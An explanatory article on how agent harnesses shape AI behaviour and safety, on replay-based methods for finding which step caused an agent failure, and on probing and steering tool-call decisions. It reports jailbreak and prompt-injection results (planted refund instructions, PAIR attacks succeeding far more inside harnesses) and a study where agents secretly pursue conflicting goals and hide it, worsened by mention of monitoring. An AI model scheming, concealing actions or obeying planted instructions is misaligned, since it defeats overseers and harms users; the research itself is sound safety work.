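A harness can change what an agent does without changing its overall score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model, though neither has a clearly larger effect on overall scores.

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compares the mixes of actions that agents take, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two mixes are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. The divergence was 0.17 to 0.35 bits between harnesses, and at most 0.003 bits between two trained versions of the model in the same harness.

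This comparison is biased towards finding a larger effect from the harness, because two versions of one model are more alike than two different models, and harnesses that offer different tools will produce different mixes of actions almost by definition. Still, success rates alone would not show most of the harness's effect on behaviour. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 solved about 97% of the tasks in each harness, but it used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

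### Taking a harness apart

Replacing a harness changes the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with three features they could switch off one at a time.

The first feature summarizes older parts of the conversation as the model's input fills up. With it switched off, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 browser runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. On calculation tasks, switching it off made almost no difference.

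The second feature keeps a written plan in the model's context. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B stopped much sooner on browser tasks. The median run length fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and the success rate fell from 18% to about zero. The success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same tasks didn't change.

The third feature shows the model all its tools directly. The alternative hides them behind a search function, and the model must call any tool it finds through a special command. In 95 of 96 calculation runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found a tool but called it by name instead of using the command, and the harness rejected the call. The scores stayed the same, but the runs used three times as much text.

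Harness features can also interfere with each other. In the experiment with all 32 combinations of five components, *More Is Not Always Better* found that an 8-billion-parameter model did better on HotpotQA with tool use alone than with all five, with average scores of 0.233 and 0.177 over ten repetitions. In one repetition, this model's score fell from 0.284 to 0.212 when tool use was combined with a reflection step, which asks the model to evaluate its own work. The same addition raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, but that result comes from a single repetition and may not hold up. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the additional components hardly mattered.

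### Safety behaviour

Even when the harness share is low, a harness can have a large effect on safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. One harness let the model use a few simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticize the first answer. Each of these lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, made the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

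The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. As in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, these are shares of the variance in single responses, so the harness's low share is unsurprising.

One of the benchmarks measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic by 16.8 points and Llama 4 became less sycophantic by 18.8 points, a difference of 35.6 points on the same questions.

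Map-reduce seems to have done at least some of this by changing the question. The benchmark is multiple-choice, but the harness usually lost the answer options when it split up a question, so the model answered open questions and had to convert its answers into a choice at the end. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the sycophancy questions in open form raised the score by 19.6 points, though some of that gap may come from scoring the two forms differently. A harness can change a model's behaviour by changing what the model reads.

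The agents in these harnesses had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so they couldn't do much damage. Studies of more capable agents reach different conclusions about whether the model or the harness matters more. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on the same model could be more than four times as successful in one harness as in another. The safest model was GLM-5.2 in the Nanobot harness, but MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw and Hermes.

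*ActBench* (2026) found that the model mattered more than the harness. Changing only the model changed the attack success rate by 84.3%. With one model held fixed, attacks succeeded at least 73.7% of the time in every harness, so the success rates can't have differed by more than about 26 points between harnesses.

*ActBench* might have found a larger harness effect if its fixed model had been safer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that weaker models caused harm in most harnesses, while whether a stronger model caused harm on a task often depended on the harness. If a model falls for most attacks in every harness, changing the harness makes little difference.

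A test of the bare model can also miss weaknesses that appear once it runs in a harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the same model ran in science-agent harnesses. Some harnesses made little difference to how the model responded to plain harmful requests, so a developer who tested only plain requests might have thought the agent was as safe as the model.

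### Goals, hints and monitoring in the prompt

A few sentences in the system prompt can have a larger effect than a change of harness. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five models for scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned one. Each of the 400 scenarios gave the agent a role, some files and tools, and an ordinary task that it could finish honestly. The researchers then added or removed parts of the prompt.

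With none of the additions, agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. When the prompt also gave the agent a long-term goal, such as making sure its employer keeps using it, the rate rose to between 74% and 81%. A threat of bad consequences for failure, without the goal, raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

Hints about how to pursue the goal affected models differently. A light hint brought two Qwen models to about 99%. OpenAI's o1 reached 71% with a light hint and 98% with a detailed one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 63% to 69%.

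Telling the agent that someone was monitoring its actions, but not its reasoning, didn't help. The rate rose by about 5 points for o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning the monitoring may draw the model's attention to the conflict.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact rates. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during development, so the 22% to 32% range doesn't estimate how often agents scheme in ordinary use. A language model also judged the runs, with 83% accuracy, 83% precision and 100% recall against human labels. These figures are consistent only if it flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people had judged to be free of scheming. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the judge would clear an honest agent.

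The jump of about 50 points is harder to dismiss because the same judge scored both conditions, but its meaning is less clear. An agent that follows a goal in its system prompt is partly doing what it was told, so whoever wrote the prompt has a good deal of control over the result. But in the versions without hints, the prompt didn't tell the agent to hide what it was doing, and the hiding came from the model.

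Ruan and colleagues think that the scheming without a stated goal came from the agent's role, the task and the available tools, but they didn't vary the tools separately. One could test a tool's effect by removing it and rerunning the scenario, as long as the task can still be done honestly without it. A drop in scheming would show that the tool made a difference, but not that the model had become more honest, since the agent might just have lost the means to scheme.

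### Claude Code in March and April 2026

People can easily blame the model for the effects of a change in the harness. In March 2026, for example, users of Claude Code began to complain that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

The first came on March 4. Claude Code has a setting for how long the model reasons before it responds, and Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, the medium setting had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7.

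The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. The new code should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

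The third change, made on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, but removed the instruction on April 20 because, in combination with other prompt changes, it had made the model worse at programming.

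Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, had none of these problems. This rough control group is good evidence that the weights weren't responsible. Most Claude Code users saw only the one product get worse, and because the three changes affected different people at different times, the decline looked general but inconsistent.

Anthropic had trouble finding the causes too. At first, the company couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug, which had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug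 in most command-line sessions.

Several weeks of testing had found no problems with the new prompt. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Testing both models was important because the new prompt and Opus 4.7 arrived on the same day, April 16. Anyone who compared Claude Code before and after that date could have been comparing two models as well as two prompts. The prompt lowered the older model's score too, so the new model couldn't be the whole explanation.

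### Models tuned to particular harnesses

Developers adjust harnesses to suit particular models, so some pairings in a crossed design fit better than others. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model, and it does similar work for each release. A company that runs another developer's model in Claude Code is using a harness tuned for a different model. If the model does badly there, the poor fit may be the cause, and the model might do well in a harness designed for it.

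When the variance is split, such a mismatch counts mainly as interaction between model and harness. A study with many mismatched pairs can therefore report a larger share of variance for the harness than a company would see when choosing among well-matched agents.

A model doesn't always perform best in its own developer's harness. In *MedicalHarness*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the browser tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex and 26% of them when run in Claude Code. An auditor should therefore test the model and harness that a company uses together and, if possible, any combinations it might switch to.

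Even a perfect set of comparisons would describe only averages. Suppose a model sends refunds to the wrong card in 30% of runs in one harness and 10% in another. The harness accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. But when a refund goes wrong in the first harness, we can't tell from these rates whether the second would have prevented the error, because some refunds go wrong in both. To find out, somebody has to go back to that run and change one step at a time.

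## Rerunning a recorded run to find the deciding step

The step that carries out a harmful action often isn't the step where the agent decided on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund function and writes a confirmation. The call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. If a developer blamed the call and rewrote the function, the agent would still obey planted instructions.

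### Asking a model to read the log

The easiest way to look for the deciding step is to ask a model to find it in the log. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed runs by teams of agents, in which experts marked the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The best method in the original study picked the marked step only about 14% of the time.

Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on each other, found the marked step in 46.0% of the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of its hand-crafted ones. The strongest model without such help, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported results 4.4 and 3.5 percentage points above the previous best. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*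 (2026) describes a method that filters the log first, and it reached 50% on a similar test.

Finding the right agent is easier, with accuracies of 68% to 73% in these studies. One agent may act many times in a run, so a guess can be right about the agent but wrong about the step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

All these scores measure agreement with labels, which have their own problems. Liao and colleagues define the deciding step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. But the experts who labelled Who&When chose that step without rerunning anything, and Liao and colleagues' method also asks a model what would have happened instead of rerunning the task.

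A step's position can also predict whether it was labeled as the deciding step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. Most failures in their customer-service runs were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the task was still possible. No step had ruined such a run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, at the end of the run.

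They then replayed the failed runs to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. The other 89% had no such action for a search to find.

### Changing a step and running on

Shah's method tests a step by changing it and letting the agent continue:

1. Record what the model received at each step, what it did and what the tools returned.
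2. Restore the exact state before the chosen step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far.
3. Apply one of five interventions. The tester can redraw the model's action from the same model and input, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from that step onward.
4. Let the agent run to the end many times, and score each outcome with a rule, such as 1 if a forbidden refund went out and 0 if it didn't.
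5. Compare these outcomes with the recorded one, and report a confidence interval for the difference.

The basic test is to redraw a step by sampling again from the same model with the same input, so that only chance can change the output. If the run often succeeds after a step is redrawn, the agent could easily have acted differently at that step.

But in a rerun the agent also makes every later choice again, and this can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose an agent picks a greeting and then decides whether to obey a planted instruction, which it does 40% of the time whatever the greeting. In the recorded run it obeyed. If a tester redraws the decision, the agent refuses in 60% of reruns. Redrawing the greeting gives the same 60%, because the agent then has to make the decision again too, so the greeting appears to matter as much as the decision.

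Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing a later step no longer rescues the run. In the example, the rule correctly selects the decision.

Shah tried the method on small artificial systems with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the rule identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, each with probability 0.3. Redrawing both leaves a bad outcome in 0.3² = 9% of reruns, so together they account for 0.91 of the recorded failure.

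Testing the two steps one at a time overstates their combined effect. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, and the effect is 0.91. Redrawing only the later step leaves 30% of reruns bad, an effect of 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.61. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values, with each step either kept as recorded or redrawn. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The estimator therefore works on a system this simple.

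### A four-step chain

A slightly longer example shows how much depends on what happens to the later steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analyses an artificial run with four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1:

1. An idle step, which is a fair coin toss that nothing else uses.
2. A retrieval, also a fair coin toss. One can think of 1 as finding a document that favours a refund.
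3. Another idle coin toss.
4. A tool call, which copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's value. In the recorded run, the four steps had the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

To measure what Mahale calls the marginal effect, we redraw a step and let everything after it vary. Redrawing the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.5, so the effect is −0.5. Redrawing the idle step before it also redraws the retrieval, so the effect is again −0.5. Redrawing either the second idle step or the tool call leaves the retrieval at 1 but redraws the tool call, so the average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05.

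Mahale proves that the retrieval and the idle step before it have equal marginal effects on every possible run of this chain, so no cut-off for effect size could separate them.

The alternative is to reuse the recorded random numbers for all later steps. A computer makes a random choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the probabilities. In the recorded run, the number drawn for the tool call was 0.77, which is below 0.9, so the tool call copied the retrieval. With the later numbers fixed, redrawing an idle step has an effect of exactly zero. Redrawing the retrieval gives a 0 half the time. The tool call then copies it and the outcome falls to 0, so the average effect is −0.5.

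We can split this effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the tool call. To measure the direct effect, we redraw the retrieval but hold the tool call at 1, as in the recorded run. The outcome then falls only to 0.5 when the retrieval comes out as 0, so the average is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect, which the retrieval has by changing the tool call.

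| Step | Marginal effect | Effect with shared random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Holding the tool call fixed makes the rerun less realistic. When the retrieval is 0, the tool call would otherwise be 1 only a tenth of the time, so the direct effect depends partly on a sequence that the agent would rarely produce.

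### When a decisive step scores zero

With shared random numbers, an idle step always scores zero, but a step that isn't idle can score zero too. In about one run in ten, the tool call draws a number above 0.9 and takes the opposite value from the retrieval. Reusing that number keeps them opposite every time, with one at 1 and the other at 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so redrawing the retrieval has an effect of exactly zero.

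The retrieval still matters in such a run. Its direct effect is 0.25 in size, but the mediated effect is equally large and has the opposite sign. The marginal effect is zero as well. More reruns won't help because the cancellation is exact.

The exact cancellation happens only because the two halves of the outcome have equal weight, which Mahale chose as the worst case for the method. With five other weightings, no simulated run gave an exact zero. Partial cancellation is still possible in real agents. For example, a retrieved document might support a refund and also cause a later check to flag the case.

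The mediated share of a step's influence is also meaningless when the step's direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In a variant of the chain, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Its mediated share is then 133%, so a ranking by this share would put the retrieval above a step that acts entirely through later steps, whose share is 100%.

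### Two rules with different answers

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 simulated runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call every time. The step with the largest effect under shared random numbers was the retrieval in 52 runs. In the other eight, the tool call went against the retrieval, so the retrieval's effect was zero.

Both rules are sound, but they suit different purposes. One picks the tool call, the last point at which the outcome can still change, and the other picks the retrieval, the step whose own result made the most difference. Someone who wants to stop bad refunds might add a check before the tool call, while someone who wants to know why the agent keeps attempting them should look at the retrieval.

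The step that Shah's rule selects can also depend on the number of reruns. The tool call's effect in the recorded run is only 0.05. With a handful of reruns, this effect wouldn't be distinguishable from chance, so the rule would select the retrieval. With thousands, it would select the tool call, even though the agent hadn't changed. An auditor should therefore report the effect size and the number of reruns along with the selected step.

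### Would the agent have recovered anyway?

A tester can also correct a step instead of redrawing it, and see whether the agent then succeeds. But agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), rerunning failed web tasks from the start, with no diagnosis, repaired 6.9% of them. Two methods that first gave the agent feedback on its mistakes repaired fewer. One rerun reached the accepted answer, 30%, without fixing whatever had gone wrong. The agent acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the evidence the task required.

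Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to deal with this. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, on jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries. When an agent fails, another model reads the whole run, chooses one step and writes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action, which is the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

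The placebo matters even for failures that seem hard to recover from. Canale and Soulis kept only failures in which the agent rarely succeeded when restarted from its first irreversible action, averaging 3.5%. But when they replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of recovery evidently varies along a run, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

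Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models tested on 62 failures, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points, and would have scored 47.4 with more reasoning. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired.

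In one 44-step run, the agent's email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once with the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and successes fell from three to none.

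This run had at least two steps where a single change could prevent the failure. A successful repair therefore doesn't show where the failure began, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can fix the outcome.

The last-step shortcut did badly under this test. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to correct the final step of every run. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if models had been scored on agreement with the other models' most common choice.

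Explaining a failure afterwards is also different from preventing it. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end, and replace at most one irreversible action in each. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. The study covers only one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same small model.

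*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the responsible step by testing corrections. A model proposes up to three small corrections for each step of a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across school maths, programming, web search and medical questions.

These repairs are weaker evidence than ReplayRCA's. For the web tasks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, because Bonagiri and colleagues could not rerun it exactly. The model that wrote the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On SealQA Hard, the web-search benchmark, the full method repaired 21.9% of failures, and withholding the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points.

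A best-of-three score also needs a placebo comparison wherever the later steps can vary. If an agent recovers without help in 27.7% of reruns, at least one of three attempts will succeed 62% of the time, even if every correction is useless.

On the programming tasks, having the model rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. So a developer who only wants the task done may not need to find the responsible step. Finding it matters more to someone who has to explain the failure or keep it from happening again.

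### Memory, user text or tool output

An action may need explaining even when the run didn't fail. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund when a customer asks about a delayed shipment. The customer may be delighted, and the log shows no error. The agent issued the refund because its memory contained a record of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

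Qian and colleagues trace such actions to parts of the model's input. They show the model the run one piece at a time and calculate how probable the eventual action is after each piece. A piece that makes the action much more likely is a candidate cause. Within that piece, they delete each sentence in turn to see how far the probability drops, and test how well each sentence predicts the action by itself. Across eight constructed cases, the top-scoring sentence was, about 94% of the time, one that all five human annotators had marked.

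That result didn't carry over to a larger and harder test. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled 1,351 runs with the part of the input most responsible for an action, such as a user's request, a tool result, a memory entry or a skill file. Revealing the run piece by piece found the labelled cause 37% of the time, compared with 54% for deleting one piece at a time from the full run.

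Which method found more causes depended on the kind of action. For ordinary actions that advanced the user's task, revealing found 62% of the causes and deleting found 37%. When the agent had refused an unsafe request, revealing found 15% and deleting found 70%.

Each method has a weakness that may contribute to this. If a memory note and a tool result both recommend a refund, deleting either one has little effect because the other remains. Revealing the pieces in order gives most of the credit to whichever recommendation comes first.

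Causes further from the action were also harder to find. For unsafe actions, deletion found 85% of causes immediately before the action but only 37% of earlier ones. In long runs, the evidence is therefore weakest for the causes a person would have the most trouble spotting.

A model produced Chen and colleagues' labels and people reviewed them, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable alternative explanations. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey, ranks deletion tests of this kind below replay as evidence. A deletion test can show that an action depended on a sentence, but to find out whether the run would have ended differently without it, someone has to remove the sentence and let the agent continue.

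### Limits of replay

Tools with real effects are the most obvious obstacle. Rerunning a refund 100 times in a live shop would pay the customer 100 times. Shah used mock tools, and Canale and Soulis used a simulation that could restore its own state exactly. Liu and Li note that a text log isn't enough to restore the state of a real business, because some data is hidden, some operations can't be reversed and outside services change. If a fraud-checking service has updated its rules since the original run, the rerun tests the agent with different information.

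The model call itself may not be repeatable. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The lab got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments) and diverged at the 103rd.

The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches whose size depended on how busy it was, which slightly altered the arithmetic. With software that gave the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Where such software isn't available, a tester can rerun the original step unchanged and measure how often the result differs. An effect no larger than that background variation shouldn't count.

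Shared random numbers are also much harder to use with a language model than with four coin tosses. A model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 100,000, and changing an early step shifts the probabilities of later tokens. If the change moves 18% of the probability from some tokens to others, the best possible way of matching the two runs would still give the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the random number can match far less often. The computer lays the probabilities end to end and takes the token where the number falls, so a shift near the start moves all the later boundaries. In one of Mahale's simulations with 100,000 tokens, the two runs chose the same token 0.4% of the time. The simulation used artificial probabilities, and nobody knows how large the loss would be for a real agent.

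Keeping a log detailed enough for replay can also change how the agent behaves. Bonagiri and colleagues required their agent to label each step and list what that step depended on. This lowered its accuracy on the maths problems from 88.1% to 75.0%. An auditor who imposes such a format for the investigation may therefore be studying an agent that behaves differently from the one that failed.

The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps. Redrawing each step of such a run 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, would take about 44,000 further steps. Computing Shapley values takes many more because it involves testing combinations. Having a model read the log and suggest a few candidates, then rerunning only those, takes fewer steps but will miss a deciding step that the model overlooks.

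Finally, redrawing can't measure the effect of a step that always comes out the same way. If the tool call in Mahale's chain copied the retrieval every time, redrawing it would never change anything, so its effect would be zero by every measure even though it still determines half the outcome. Testers should therefore report how often redrawing changed the action. If it never did, they can force a different action and see what follows. That would show how much depends on the model's choice at that step, but not why the model always makes the same choice.

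## Where the decision is made inside the model

Rerunning a step doesn't show how the model chooses an action. Many agents write out reasoning before a tool call. A reader can follow the decision in that text if the text determines the action, but the model may instead choose the action first and then write reasons for it.

To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a vector, a list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer updates. At the end of the stack, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

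### Probes, steering and patching

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the model's behaviour from one of these vectors. To build one for tool calls, a researcher collects vectors from many runs, notes which runs led to a tool call, and fits a weight to each number in the vector. The prediction is

probability of a tool call = σ(w · x)

where x is the vector, w · x is the weighted sum of its numbers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

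An accurate probe shows that the vector contains information about the coming action, but not that the model uses that information to choose the action. Suppose customers who write in capitals usually get refunds because their goods are usually damaged. A probe could predict refunds from information about the capitals in the vector, even if the model ignored the capitals when deciding.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to find out which information it uses. In activation steering, they average the activation vectors from runs with a tool call, subtract the average from runs without one, and add the difference to the model's activations during a new run. If the model starts calling tools, and an unrelated vector of the same size has no such effect, the model's decisions respond to the direction of the added vector. But adding a large vector can put the model into a state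 it never reaches on its own, so steering may exaggerate how much that direction matters in normal use.

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model refunds customer A but not customer B. A researcher reruns B's case but replaces the vector at one layer and one position in the text with the one from A's case. If the model now refunds B, the difference between the cases that changed the decision passes through that point. The result may not hold for other pairs of customers.

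### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) uses probes and steering on two small open-weight models that reason in text, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, mix requests that need a tool with requests that don't need one or that no available tool can fulfil.

The probe read the model's vector just before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen tool-call case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without a call, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

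This is weaker evidence of an early decision than it looks. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, anyone who reads the request can predict that the model won't call the tool. The vector might encode only the mismatch between request and tool, not a decision. When the early and late predictions differ, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

Steering gives better evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to suppress tool calls in 100 cases where the model normally made one, and to induce them in 100 where it didn't, for each model and test set. They summarize the results as behaviour flipping in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

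| Model and test set | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions at all.

When steering changed the model's action, its reasoning often justified the new one. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

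Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the normal reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they classified 58 of the cases where steering had induced a call the same way. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B's reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, Qwen3-4B acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

When steering suppressed a tool call, the reasoning was more likely to become long and hesitant. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched immediately. Under steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the city needed a state, and asked the user for more information.

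In these runs, the added vector caused the action but the text didn't mention it, so a fluent reason is poor evidence of what caused an action.

But the experiment doesn't show that the model normally decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering vector from the moment before the reasoning began, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering suppressed 18% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call rather than 49%, and induced calls in 29% of cases rather than 62%. The reasoning text may therefore have contributed to the effect, or the longer output may have given the vector more chances to affect the model. A cleaner test would add the vector only before the model writes its first word.

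### A default set by the harness

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, removed this complication by switching the reasoning off. The first token their main model, Qwen3-8B, writes then shows its decision, because that token either opens a tool call or starts an ordinary reply. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

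Patching a single vector was enough to reverse the decision. Gong and colleagues copied the vector at layer 24, at the last position before the reply, from "write" requests into the paired "discuss" requests. The model then called the tool in all 200 held-out pairs. They also averaged the difference between the two types' vectors over the other 300 pairs to get what they call the tool-call vector. Adding it to "discuss" requests always produced a call, and subtracting it from "write" requests always prevented one.

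They then looked for what makes the model inclined to call a tool in the first place. The harness supplies three kinds of text: instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a format template that shows how to write a call. Removing them in various combinations changed the probability of a tool call a great deal:

| Text from the harness | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
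|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |
| No tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template makes calling a tool the default, and the tool descriptions help the request override that default. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the default applies only when there is a task.

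Verbs such as "discuss" activate features, or recurring patterns of computation, that suppress the model's default of calling a tool, while verbs such as "write" mostly leave that default in place. When Gong and colleagues switched off the five most suppressive of about 655,000 features, the model went from never calling a tool on requests for analysis to calling one on 25.5% of them, even though the wording of the requests was the same.

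Whoever writes the format template has some control over how readily the agent acts, perhaps without knowing it. A company whose agent calls tools too readily might keep rewriting the role instructions when the cause is boilerplate about formatting.

Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although the vector generalized less well to new kinds of request in the Granite model. They also tested Qwen3-8B's vector on long customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. Adding it produced a tool call on 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, while subtracting it stopped only 37% of calls. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. They describe the vector as necessary for a tool call, which fits their one-verb pairs better than these runs, where the model still made most of its calls after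 the vector was subtracted.

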